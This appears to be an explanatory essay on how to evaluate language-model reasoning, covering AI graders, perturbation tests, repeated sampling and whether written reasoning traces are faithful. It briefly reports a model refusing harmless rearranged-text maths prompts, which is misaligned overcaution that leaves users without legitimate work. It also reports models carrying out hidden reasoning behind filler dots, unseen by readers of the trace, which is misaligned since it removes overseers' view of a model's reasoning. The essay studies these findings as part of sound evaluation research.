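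Graders are more generous in some subjects than in others. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had experts grade more than 1,300 proofs by five models to 272 university-level problems. Seven models then graded the same proofs. These judges tended to be too generous in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick gave scores that were 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Several were too harsh in complex analysis, where experts often accept proofs that leave out routine steps. So even an average over many proofs could favour one model over another if the two models attempted problems in different subjects.

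A judge can pass about the same share of proofs as experts do and still disagree with them about many individual proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest rate among the seven judges. But DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those that they passed, and these errors largely cancelled out in its overall pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them.

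How far to trust a pass also depends on who wrote the proof. Experts had failed about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed. Suppose a much weaker model gets only 10 proofs in 100 right. With the same error rates, GPT-5.2 Pro would pass about 9 of the 10 correct proofs and 34 of the 90 incorrect ones, so about four out of five passes would be mistakes.

### Valid answers with invalid reasoning

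Most flawed solutions to mathematics problems end in a wrong answer. A grader can therefore catch most of them by solving the problem and comparing final answers, without checking the steps.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a test on which this method fails. They made 1,001 solutions with invalid reasoning that end in the original, valid answer. For some, they removed a fact needed to solve the question. For others, they shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, or had a model write a circular argument. They then asked nine reasoning models to grade the solutions, judging the reasoning strictly, and counted a flaw as caught if the model gave less than full marks.

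All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, and they caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer. When a flawed solution ended in a valid answer, OpenAI's o1 caught only 25.2%, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. Most of the models were far worse at catching these solutions than at solving the problems. Members of the public, who worked on an easier subset, solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with valid answers.

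One question describes a 60-mile bicycle trip in which Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. The flawed solution subtracts 20 from 60 and then gives 25 as the answer, without subtracting the last 15 miles. DeepSeek-R1 detected the missing subtraction but did not count it as an error, inferring that the student must have done it "internally".

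In many of the transcripts, the grader first solved the problem itself, found the same answer in the solution, and then approved the steps or made excuses for them. Sun and colleagues also took solutions that four open-weight models had wrongly approved and added 1 to the final answer, changing nothing else. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts flipped to "incorrect", depending on the model. Replacing the model's internal activations for the answer, without changing the text, had a similar effect.

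This shows that the answer affects the verdict, but not that the graders ignored the steps. Changing the answer adds an error, so a grader who had checked every step and found the original gaps acceptable would also reject the new version. Some of the gaps arguably are acceptable. One of the "circular" solutions includes, amid a lot of invented jargon, a valid check that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make the required 60 vehicles. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks because of that check. People also did little better than chance at catching missing steps. So the models' poor performance is partly a disagreement about how much a solution has to spell out, although they had instructions to mark such gaps down. That disagreement doesn't excuse approving a solution to an unanswerable question. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that answer-checking is not the only cause of the failures.

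If a grader only compares answers, its grade for reasoning is just a second grade for the answer. It passes every solution with a right answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound. By Bayes' rule, once the evaluator has marked the answer, a pass from this grader doesn't change the odds that the reasoning is sound.

The models in this test fall between that and real checking. GPT-5 passed 48.4% of the flawed solutions with valid answers and more than 90% of the sound ones, so a pass from it roughly doubles the odds that the reasoning is sound. A pass from o1 multiplies those odds by only about 1.25, and a pass from Claude Fable 5 multiplies them by more than 5. These factors apply to flaws like the planted ones, and could be quite different for mistakes that models make on their own.

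An evaluator who tests a grader on an ordinary batch of solutions could easily miss the problem. Suppose the batch includes 100 flawed solutions, 90 with wrong answers and 10 with right ones. GPT-5 would catch about 88 of the 90 and 5 of the 10, or 93% in total, which looks excellent. But checking only the final answers would catch all 90, so the grader adds only the 5 flawed solutions that this check would miss. To find out whether a grader checks reasoning, the evaluator has to test it on flawed solutions with right answers and report that result separately.

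Training a model to score individual steps doesn't remove the weakness. One such model caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with valid answers.

### When the world supplies the verdict

Graders can eventually check forecasts and decisions against what happened, which doesn't depend on their taste. But outcomes depend partly on luck, and people tend to forget this when they judge the reasoning behind a decision.

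In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five experiments on this tendency, which they called *outcome bias*. In one of their cases, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants judged the decision more favourably when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the man had died. The physician faced the same odds in both versions, so the outcome had no bearing on how well he had reasoned. Baron and Hershey found the same bias with gambles for money. When asked, participants said that outcomes should not count, but they had let outcomes affect their ratings anyway.

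Outcomes are legitimate evidence of someone's judgement when we don't know what they knew. Suppose a careful surgeon chooses patients whose risk of dying is 8%, and a careless one chooses patients whose risk is 16%. If we don't know which surgeon operated, a death doubles the odds that it was the careless one. A success multiplies those odds by 84/92, or about 0.91, so one success is very weak evidence of good judgement, though a long record of successes could be strong evidence.

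Forecasts are easier to score than decisions because a forecaster can state a probability. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that an event has a 60% chance of happening. Forecaster B gets this exactly right, while forecaster A says 90%:

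| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says 90%** | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| **B says 60%** | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

A scores better on a single event 60% of the time, so anyone who judges by one event will probably prefer A, the worse forecaster. A grader who read the forecasts before the event might also prefer A, because A sounds more certain.

Now suppose they make the same forecasts for 200 independent events, each with a 60% chance. A scores better overall only if more than 150 of the events happen. The expected number is 120, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the chance of this is about 3 in a million.

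Few comparisons are this easy. If A had said 65% instead of 90%, the expected difference between their scores would be just 0.0025, and would reach two standard errors only after about 1,500 events. The events must also be independent. If 200 share prices all depend on one interest-rate decision, forecasting them is closer to forecasting one event than 200. And the forecasters must answer the same questions, because even a perfect forecaster would average 0.24 on events with a 60% chance but about 0.05 on events with a 95% chance.

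A good Brier score over many events is evidence that a forecaster is reliable, but it is little evidence of how the forecaster reasons. A forecaster who copied the odds from a betting market would score as well as the market. A skilled forecaster can also be biased towards style. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues converted Claude Sonnet 4.6's review scores into probabilities that the conference would accept each paper, the Brier score was 0.215, somewhat better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast. Yet Sonnet was also the reviewer whose scores depended most on how confident a paper sounded.

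Many plans and pieces of advice are tried only once, so an evaluator can't average out the effect of luck on their results. Hiding the result from the grader can prevent outcome bias, but the grader then has only the argument to judge, and may favour longer or more confidently worded arguments.

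## What can be learned by changing or repeating the question?

In the early 1900s a German mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. When someone told Hans that the eighth of the month was a Tuesday and asked for the date of the following Friday, he tapped his hoof eleven times. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a vet, a circus manager and several schoolteachers, concluded that there was no trick.

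The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions of the test. Hans could still answer when strangers asked the questions, which ruled out fraud by von Osten. But he got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, and only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. He also needed the questioner to know the answer. Pfungst noticed that people tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. Hans stopped tapping when he saw this change.

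More right answers at ordinary exhibitions would not have revealed this, because a horse that calculates and a horse that watches the questioner would both have given them. Even the test with blinders is slightly ambiguous, since blinders might upset a horse that can calculate. That explanation is less plausible for his failures when he could see the questioner but the questioner didn't know the answer. Critics of Pfungst add that he never managed to make Hans tap a particular wrong number by giving the cues himself at the wrong moment, which would have been even stronger evidence.

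### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

Evaluators can do something similar with a language model by changing a question and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Suppose a baker fills 6 boxes with 8 rolls each and sells 15 rolls, so that 33 are left. Adding that five of the rolls are slightly smaller than the rest should leave the answer at 33. Putting 9 rolls in each box should raise it to 39. Two bad methods would do as follows:

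| | Original | Five rolls are smaller | 9 rolls in each box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 33 | 33 | 39 |
| Recall "33" from a similar problem | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Multiply the first two numbers and subtract the others | 33 | 28 | 39 |

Each change exposes one of the bad methods but misses the other, so a good test includes some changes that should alter the answer and some that shouldn't. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) makes the same point about reasoning tests in general. A system can look stable because it ignores what the evaluator changed, or responsive because its answers are unstable anyway.

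The evaluator must decide in advance which changes should matter. Kim and Kim illustrate this with puzzles about coloured grids. In one puzzle, every coloured square drops down its column. A related puzzle adds a grey background, which doesn't change the rule. In another, connected squares have to drop as one object, so a solver that kept moving squares individually would get it wrong.

An evaluator can score some changes to a question without an answer key. Multiplying two numbers by 5 also multiplies their greatest common divisor by 5, so a model that answers 21 for 1071 and 462 should answer 105 for 5355 and 2310. The shortcut that looks only for factors of 2 and 3 would answer 3 both times, and an evaluator could tell that at least one answer was wrong without knowing either correct answer.

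The main difficulty is that a change may affect more than the evaluator intended. Putting 7,389 rolls in each box tests whether the model has memorised the answer, but it also makes the multiplication harder, so a wrong answer might come from an arithmetic mistake.

### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

The best-known test with irrelevant information is GSM-Symbolic (2024), by a team that included several of the Apple researchers behind *The Illusion of Thinking*. They generated new versions of school arithmetic problems from templates. Adding a single clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). The models tested are long out of date. The same paper notes that most such studies apply each change at only one strength, so they can't show how accuracy falls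 as the distraction grows.

More recent models have a similar weakness on harder problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics, with and without a "red herring", a passage of typically 37 words that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Each version came with and without a request for a complete explanation, and every model answered every version five times. With the request, the results were:

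| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matched the reference solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Gave an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer followed from the explanation | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Consistency across five attempts (1 = never changed) | 0.878 | 0.869 |

The models' explanations were about as full and coherent as before, but they more often led to a wrong answer. A reader who checked only that the conclusion followed from the steps would not have noticed the errors. Asking the same model again would not have helped much either, because its answers were on average almost as consistent as before.

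The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, averaged over both ways of asking, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, but its overall accuracy was only average. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the loss caused by the passage. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

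An AI judge marked most of the answers, but this probably doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. A second judge agreed with 97.6% of the marks in a sample, and accuracy fell even further, by 21 points, on the answers that a fixed rule could mark.

The models had also rated the difficulty of each problem. The passage lowered accuracy most on the problems they had rated easiest, from 66.6% to 49.0%. On those they had rated hardest, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.0%. Part of the difference arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when a distraction is added. But the models also lost a larger share of their right answers on the easiest problems, 26% compared with 16% on the hardest. The trend is no longer statistically clear when Akimitsu leaves out the problems that a model rarely solved.

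Akimitsu argues that adding a red herring to a problem separates answers a model constructs from answers it recalls. This seems too strong. The problems had never been published, so the models could not have memorised their answers, and a plausible remark can also mislead someone who works a problem out. Without scores from people on the same problems, we can't tell how many economics students would have made these mistakes. The result is better evidence of how reliable the models are than of how they reach their answers. Real economic questions usually come with irrelevant details, so a score on exam problems without them will probably overstate how well a model answers real questions.

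### Rewritten mathematics problems

Some changes to a math problem affect only how it looks. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, mixing in the lines of another problem, or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explained any disguise that needed explaining. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but two open-weight models, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%.

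Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the weakest models. Golikov and colleagues found that it had refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging characters, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to manipulate it. These refusals don't show that it was bad at the mathematics.

The open-weight models' drops in accuracy are open to a similar doubt. Golikov and colleagues conclude that these models' reasoning depends too much on standard formatting. But a model has to recover the text before it can solve the problem, and scrambled letters are especially hard for a system that reads text in word-sized pieces. Even Gemini's score on the 2024 problems fell from 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid to 65% when it ran up and down the columns, although the mathematics was identical.

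To remove the decoding step, Golikov and colleagues also put several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last. The open-weight models still did worse than when given only one problem. So part of their weakness seems to be that earlier work interferes with later work, a more serious fault than trouble reading a grid.

Other changes alter the mathematics itself. MATH-Perturb has two altered versions of each hard competition problem, one with a simple change that leaves the original method working and one with a hard change that makes it fail. According to *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B solves 94% of the problems with simple changes and 84% of those with hard ones. *SHAPE of Thinking* also compared the problem-solving techniques in six models' solutions and found that they departed further from the original solution after hard changes than after simple ones,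 so the models were adjusting their approach at least to some extent. Earlier researchers took such drops in accuracy as a sign that models apply a remembered method where it no longer fits, but part of the drop may only mean that the changed problems were harder.

A more severe change adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct answer is that no solution exists. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set up a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad-level problem will still answer correctly after the problem is changed. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, entered the competition and examined which changes made models fail. In the organisers' sample, a contradictory premise was the decisive change in 43% of cases, while surface changes such as typos rarely mattered.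 That estimate is based on only seven problems.

Ishraq and colleagues also tested 164 contradictory versions of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. In 274 attempts, the small model Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out a contradiction, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. It may have remembered that answer, since the originals are public, or solved the problem without using the premise that conflicted with the others. A test that only reworded the problems would have missed this failure.

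The other model in this test, Qwen3.5-4B, reached its 16,000-token limit in 79% of attempts, so its result is harder to interpret. Both models are far smaller than the leading models, which may be much better at detecting contradictions.

### Small changes to medical cases

A single detail in a medical case can change the correct diagnosis. *MedEinst* (2026) includes two versions of a case with the same symptoms and family history. In one the patient has previously had a collapsed lung, and in the other a blood clot in a deep vein, which makes a clot in the lung more likely. For *MamaBench* (2026), a benchmark on the health of mothers and children, three specialists wrote cases and then changed as few details as possible to make another diagnosis correct. A model shows what *MamaBench* calls *diagnostic fixation* when it gets the original case right but gives the same diagnosis for the changed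 one.

For this kind of test, it matters a lot whether the evaluator scores single cases or pairs. A model that ignores the altered detail but is otherwise perfect gets every original case right and every changed case wrong. It scores 50% on single cases, which might look like partial understanding, but 0% on pairs.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to alter medical questions themselves. Each change had to be small and plausible, and had to make a specified different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In 57.3% of the failures, the change was plausible but did not make the specified answer correct, and in 26.0% the model changed more than it needed to.

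This is probably harder than diagnosis. A doctor might respond correctly to a changed case without being able to design a good one, so the low score doesn't show that the models' diagnoses depend on the wrong details. *Beyond Accuracy* treats the result as evidence about this task, not about whether models understand causes in medicine generally. But the result does show that choosing the right answer is poor evidence that a model can work out what would make another answer right.

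### Why one change is never enough

Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, prove how many changes an evaluator needs in order to show that a system uses every input it should. Their example is the speed of an object in a video with a ruler in view. If the object moves m pixels from one frame to the next, each pixel corresponds to c millimetres, and there are f frames per second, then

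speed = m × c × f

With 10 pixels, 0.2 millimetres per pixel and 100 frames per second, the speed is 200 millimetres per second.

A model might ignore some of these inputs. To allow for this, Khanbayov and colleagues suppose that its answers follow a power law:

answer = k × m^a × c^b × f^d

Here k is a constant. A correct system has a = b = d = 1, and an exponent of 0 means that the model ignores that input. The evaluator can't see the exponents, but can change the video and compare the answers:

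- *Relabelling the ruler* so that each mark stands for twice the length doubles c, which multiplies the answer by 2^b.
- *Enlarging the picture*, ruler included, to twice its size doubles m and halves c, which multiplies the answer by 2^(a − b). The true speed stays the same.
- *Doubling the stated frame rate* multiplies the answer by 2^d.

Five possible systems would multiply their answers by these factors:

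| | Relabel the ruler | Enlarge the picture | Double the frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three inputs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores the object's movement | 2 | ½ | 2 |
| Always gives the same number | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the evaluator relabels the ruler and changes nothing else. If the answer doubles, the model uses the ruler, but it may still not use the frame rate or the object's movement. If the answer stays the same, the model doesn't use the ruler, but it could be tracking the object carefully or giving the same number for every video.

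Two changes are not enough either. An evaluator who only relabels the ruler and enlarges the picture can't tell a system that uses everything from one that ignores the frame rate. Relabelling the ruler and doubling the frame rate doesn't help the evaluator tell a system that uses everything from one that ignores the object's movement. If the evaluator enlarges the picture and doubles the frame rate, a system that ignores the frame rate looks the same as one that always gives the same number. With all three changes, every row of the table is different.

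This is because taking logarithms turns each change into a linear equation in the exponents. Enlarging the picture, for instance, gives

log(new answer ÷ old answer) = (a − b) × log 2

Finding the three unknown exponents takes three independent equations, and a system with n inputs requires at least n changes. A single change can still show whether a model uses a particular input, if it alters only that input. Making a change bigger doesn't help. For example, relabelling the ruler by a factor of 100 gives the same equation for b as relabelling it by a factor of 2, with a larger number in it.

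The proof covers only power laws. Khanbayov and colleagues show that these are exactly the systems for which a given change multiplies the answer by the same factor whatever the starting values. The divisor shortcut is not a power law. Multiplying both numbers by 2 doubles its answer, as it should, but multiplying both by 5 does not change it.

At least one real model also falls outside the theorem. Khanbayov and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts video, 27 clips of drops falling past a ruler. The model's speed estimate fell to 0.79 times the original on average when they halved the length that each mark stood for, and to 0.81 times when they doubled it. A power law would need b = +0.33 to fit the result for halving and b = −0.31 for doubling, so no power law fits both.

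Even three changes can't show which inputs a model like this uses, because it might respond differently from another starting point. The theorem therefore gives a minimum, which is exact only for unusually regular systems. Most questions put to language models also have no inputs that an evaluator could multiply by 2. But the practical advice that a second change should usually be of a different kind, rather than a stronger version of the first, seems right in general because the evaluator usually learns more from it.

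### What a model can score without looking

Khanbayov and colleagues also calculate how well a model could do on a ruler-reading test without looking at the ruler. They asked what length each mark stood for and accepted answers within 10%. The ruler showed its true scale of 1.59 millimetres per mark in a third of cases, half that (0.79) in another third, and double (3.18) in the rest.

No answer is within 10% of more than one of these values. A model that ignores the ruler can't distinguish the versions, so its answer is right at most a third of the time, whether it always gives the same number or picks one at random. Always answering 1.59 reaches this limit, so the blind baseline is exactly one third.

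This argument assumes that the versions are far enough apart and that nothing else in the video or prompt reveals which version is shown. It doesn't assume a power law. Leaving out the videos with the true scale would raise the baseline to one half. If the versions were not equally common, the baseline would be the share of the most common one.

So a score of 33% would be no evidence that a model can read the ruler, and none of the earlier tests that Khanbayov and colleagues surveyed reported such a baseline. The three models they tested scored far lower. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B got 0 of 243 right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 1 of 240. They nearly always answered 0.5 or 1 millimetre, whatever the ruler showed. (Khanbayov and colleagues had at first taken the ruler for a millimetre ruler themselves, though its marks are a sixteenth of an inch apart.)

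The three models were then told to ignore the video and always report the true scale. All three did so and got 27 of 81 right, or one third. This was better than they did when they were supposed to read the ruler, so the score alone is a very poor guide to whether a model is looking at the ruler.

### Asking the same question again

An evaluator can also leave the question alone and ask it several times. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers may differ. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested whether such differences predict mistakes. They put 130 questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sampled five answers to each, and marked the most common answer:

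| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers agreed | 381 | 40 |
| At least one answer differed | 38 | 61 |

When all five agreed, 9.5% of the answers were wrong, compared with 61.6% when they didn't. By Bayes' rule, disagreement multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by about 6.7, while agreement multiplies the odds that it is right by only about 2.3. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of a right answer than disagreement is of a wrong one, and 40 of the 101 wrong answers came with complete agreement.

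These figures probably overstate how well the method works. In 30 of the 130 questions, the model had to follow a rule, such as writing a sentence without digits, and the "answer" that Arana and colleagues compared was whether the output passed a check for that rule. Someone who can run the check doesn't need to look for disagreement. On these questions, disagreement scored 0.96 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.68 on school arithmetic and 0.66 on multiple choice.

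Repeating a question can expose noise but not bias, as with repeated grading. A model that used the divisor shortcut would answer 3 for 1071 and 462 every time.

Taking a majority vote has the same limit. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the majority of five attempts will be right 68% of the time. If it gives the right answer only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority of five will be right 32% of the time, and adding more attempts will lower that further.

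Average consistency in Akimitsu's exam stayed stable with the red herring, but two groups of models changed in opposite directions. Models that reason by default changed their answers between attempts slightly more often, and models with no reasoning mode did so slightly less often. An evaluator who relied on agreement between attempts would therefore have trusted the models with no reasoning mode a little more, even though they had become less accurate.

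Repeating a question also gives little evidence of how the model reached its answer. A model that recalls "33" for the baker's rolls will repeat it as reliably as a model that works it out. Changing the problem to put 9 rolls in each box tells the two models apart immediately. Asking different follow-up questions can also help predict a model's mistakes, and researchers have compared that method with inspecting the model's internals.

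### Revising a hypothesis or trying again

A model that fails at first and later succeeds may have learned from its mistake, or it may have succeeded just because it had more attempts. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time, even if the model learns nothing from the failures.

Kim and Kim propose a way to tell whether a model is responding to evidence or only trying again. The evaluator lets the model work until it commits to a hypothesis, then continues from that point in four copies. One copy receives evidence against the hypothesis, one receives evidence for it, one receives irrelevant information, and one receives nothing new. All four have the same budget for further attempts and computation. If the model responds to evidence, it should change only the part of the hypothesis that the evidence contradicts. If it is only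 trying again, it should behave much the same in all four copies.

One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which players have to work out the rules. In one game, the player moves a purple object by controlling two endpoints, one white and one dark grey. Suppose a model has decided that the white endpoint can move and the dark grey one is fixed. If it clicks on an empty black cell, the white endpoint moves there, which fits the hypothesis. If it clicks on the dark grey endpoint, the two endpoints swap roles. The model should then stop believing that the dark grey endpoint is fixed, but it has no reason to stop believing that the white one can move. If it clicks on an obstacle, nothing moves, so neither belief should change.

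The same design would work for the divisor problem. Suppose a model has answered 3 for 1071 and 462:

| What the evaluator adds | A model that responds to evidence | A model that gives in to any comment |
|---|---|---|
| "Both numbers are divisible by 7" | Changes its answer to 21 | Changes its answer |
| "Both numbers are divisible by 3" | Keeps 3 | Changes its answer |
| "1071 has four digits" | Keeps 3 | Changes its answer |
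| Nothing | Keeps 3 | Keeps 3 |

If the test included only the comment about 7, a reader could mistake the model's readiness to give in for good reasoning. The test also needs the copy with no comment, because a model may notice its mistake without help. If it corrected itself in 20% of runs without a comment and in 50% after the comment about 7, only the difference of 30 percentage points would be due to the evidence. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 40 runs of each copy.

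Allowing the same number of attempts in each copy matters for a similar reason. If the model could make ten further attempts after the comment about 7 but only one in the copy with no comment, its extra successes might come from the additional attempts rather than the evidence.

Kim and Kim give worked examples but no results from models, so we can't yet tell from their design how often models revise their hypotheses for good reasons. They build on an earlier benchmark, Belief-R, which tests whether a model changes a conclusion when new premises call for it and keeps it when they don't. They propose extending this to plans, programs and actions. They also accept that different mechanisms could produce the same pattern of revision.

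## Does the reasoning a model writes out show how it reached its answer?

A model's reasoning trace is another output, generated one token at a time like the answer, so it doesn't necessarily show how the model thinks. Evaluators who can get a trace can read it much faster than they can test whether the model revises its hypotheses for good reasons, which takes dozens of runs.

The written reasoning can still play a part in the computation. To choose each token, the model runs all the text so far through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic. It then adds the token to the text and starts again. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the written reasoning as the state that carries a process from one cycle to the next. If a model writes that dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, it can use 147 later without working it out again. However, a token might give the model useful information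 without meaning what a reader takes it to mean.

### Three questions about a trace

People who ask whether a trace is "real reasoning" may be asking whether its steps are valid, whether the answer depends on them, or whether they report what really caused the answer. *Faithfulness*, the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer, concerns the last of these. Here are four ways a model might deal with 1071 and 462:

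| What the model does | Valid steps? | Answer depends on the trace? | Trace reports the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works through Euclid's three divisions as it writes them | yes | yes | yes |
| Recalls 21, then writes out the same three divisions | yes | no | no |
| Writes "both divide by 3, so the answer is 3" and answers 3 because of it | no | yes | yes |
| Writes a row of dots and uses the extra cycles to calculate | no steps to check | yes | no |

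The first two models write exactly the same text, so telling them apart takes an experiment.

### How much of a trace affects the answer?

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested which steps in a model's written reasoning affect its answer. They cut the reasoning off after a given step, added "The final result is", and measured the probability the model gave to its original answer. They then slightly changed the numbers in that step, measured the probability again, and took the difference as the step's effect.

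They measured each effect twice. Leaving the earlier steps intact shows whether the model needs this one. Changing the numbers in all the earlier steps shows whether this one can lead the model to the answer without their support. The *true-thinking score* averages the two:

score = ½ × (size of the effect with earlier steps intact + size of the effect with earlier steps changed)

Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 95% to 91% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 20% when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.04 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.12. Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if it scores 0.005 or less.

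On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. All three are open-weight models. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks in which the model seemed to verify its own work. When Zhao and colleagues altered the earlier numbers, the model sometimes gave a wrong answer despite its own correct check.

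These percentages probably overstate how much of the reasoning was useless, because the score measures only a step's immediate effect. A model that has to answer right after the first line of Euclid's method may only be able to guess, whether that line gives the remainder as 147 or 149. The line would then score close to zero, even though everything after it depends on that remainder. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some causal pathways. They also found that later steps tend to score higher, which we would expect if the method undervalues early ones.

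Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it. This test has a similar weakness. Once a trace contains "147 divided by 21 leaves 0", deleting the two earlier divisions might not affect the answer, even though the model needed them to reach that step.

A training experiment gives better evidence that much of the text was dispensable. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened traces. It then solved 88% of the test problems from MATH, the same as before, using 488 tokens on average instead of 732. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but these figures give 33%.)

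### Training on the wrong traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Kambhampati's group tested whether traces need to make sense (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025). They trained small models (about 380 million parameters) from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models saw only mazes and solutions. Others also saw a trace listing the cells explored by A*, a standard search algorithm. A third group saw A* traces from different mazes instead.

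With half a million training examples, the models solved this share of new mazes of the same type:

| Training data | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% |
| Solutions with the correct traces | 79.9% |
| Solutions with traces from other mazes | 83.3% |

The model trained on mismatched traces wrote traces before answering, and a program that checks A* traces found none of them valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with cave-like mazes, which allow loops, the model trained on correct traces scored 56.2% and the one trained on mismatched traces scored 89.1%.

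Training on correct traces did not guarantee valid reasoning. On mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of the right solutions came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained the models further with rewards for right solutions only, which is roughly how developers train reasoning models. The model trained on cave mazes with correct traces then solved 89.1% of mazes, up from 56.2%, but the share of its right solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on the other mazes, that share barely changed, at 97% to 98%.

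So a model can benefit from writing a trace even if the trace is unrelated to the problem. We can't infer that large models' traces are equally irrelevant, because these models were tiny and the researchers deliberately taught some of them to write nonsense. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, but they also used mazes.

### Thinking in dots

Dots are an even more extreme case. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave a 34-million-parameter Llama model lists of digit pairs such as 12, 34, 64 and 27. The task was to determine whether a list contained three pairs whose first digits sum to a multiple of 10 and whose second digits do too. Here 12, 34 and 64 qualify, because 1 + 3 + 6 and 2 + 4 + 4 both equal 10.

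The model solved every problem when a row of dots came before the answer. Without the dots, it did badly on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. The dots help because the model computes activations for every token, whatever the token is. It can add a different pair of entries at each dot and, in the next layer, check whether a third entry completes the sum.

The model learned to use the dots only after training on worked solutions that split the problem into independent parts. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most written reasoning. In earlier tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots on ordinary questions.

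*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that frontier-scale models can now carry out several steps of hidden reasoning while producing dots or counting "1 2 3 4 5". Someone with access to the models' activations could recover the intermediate results, which a reader of the written trace would miss.

### Kambhampati's position and the case against it

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, accept that the traces models write before answering improve their answers, but deny that people can learn how a model reached its answer by reading them. They point out that training usually ignores the content of the trace. When DeepSeek's R1 writes "aha", the only change is that the text is one token longer. The readability of R1's traces isn't good evidence that they show how it reached its answers either, since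 DeepSeek used extra training to stop them from mixing English and Chinese. Kambhampati and colleagues worry that people who read such traces as thought will trust the answers too much.

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that describing its reasoning step by step should be harder for a language model than guessing the solution. He compares the written reasoning to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. Related words may help, but they don't have to form an argument.

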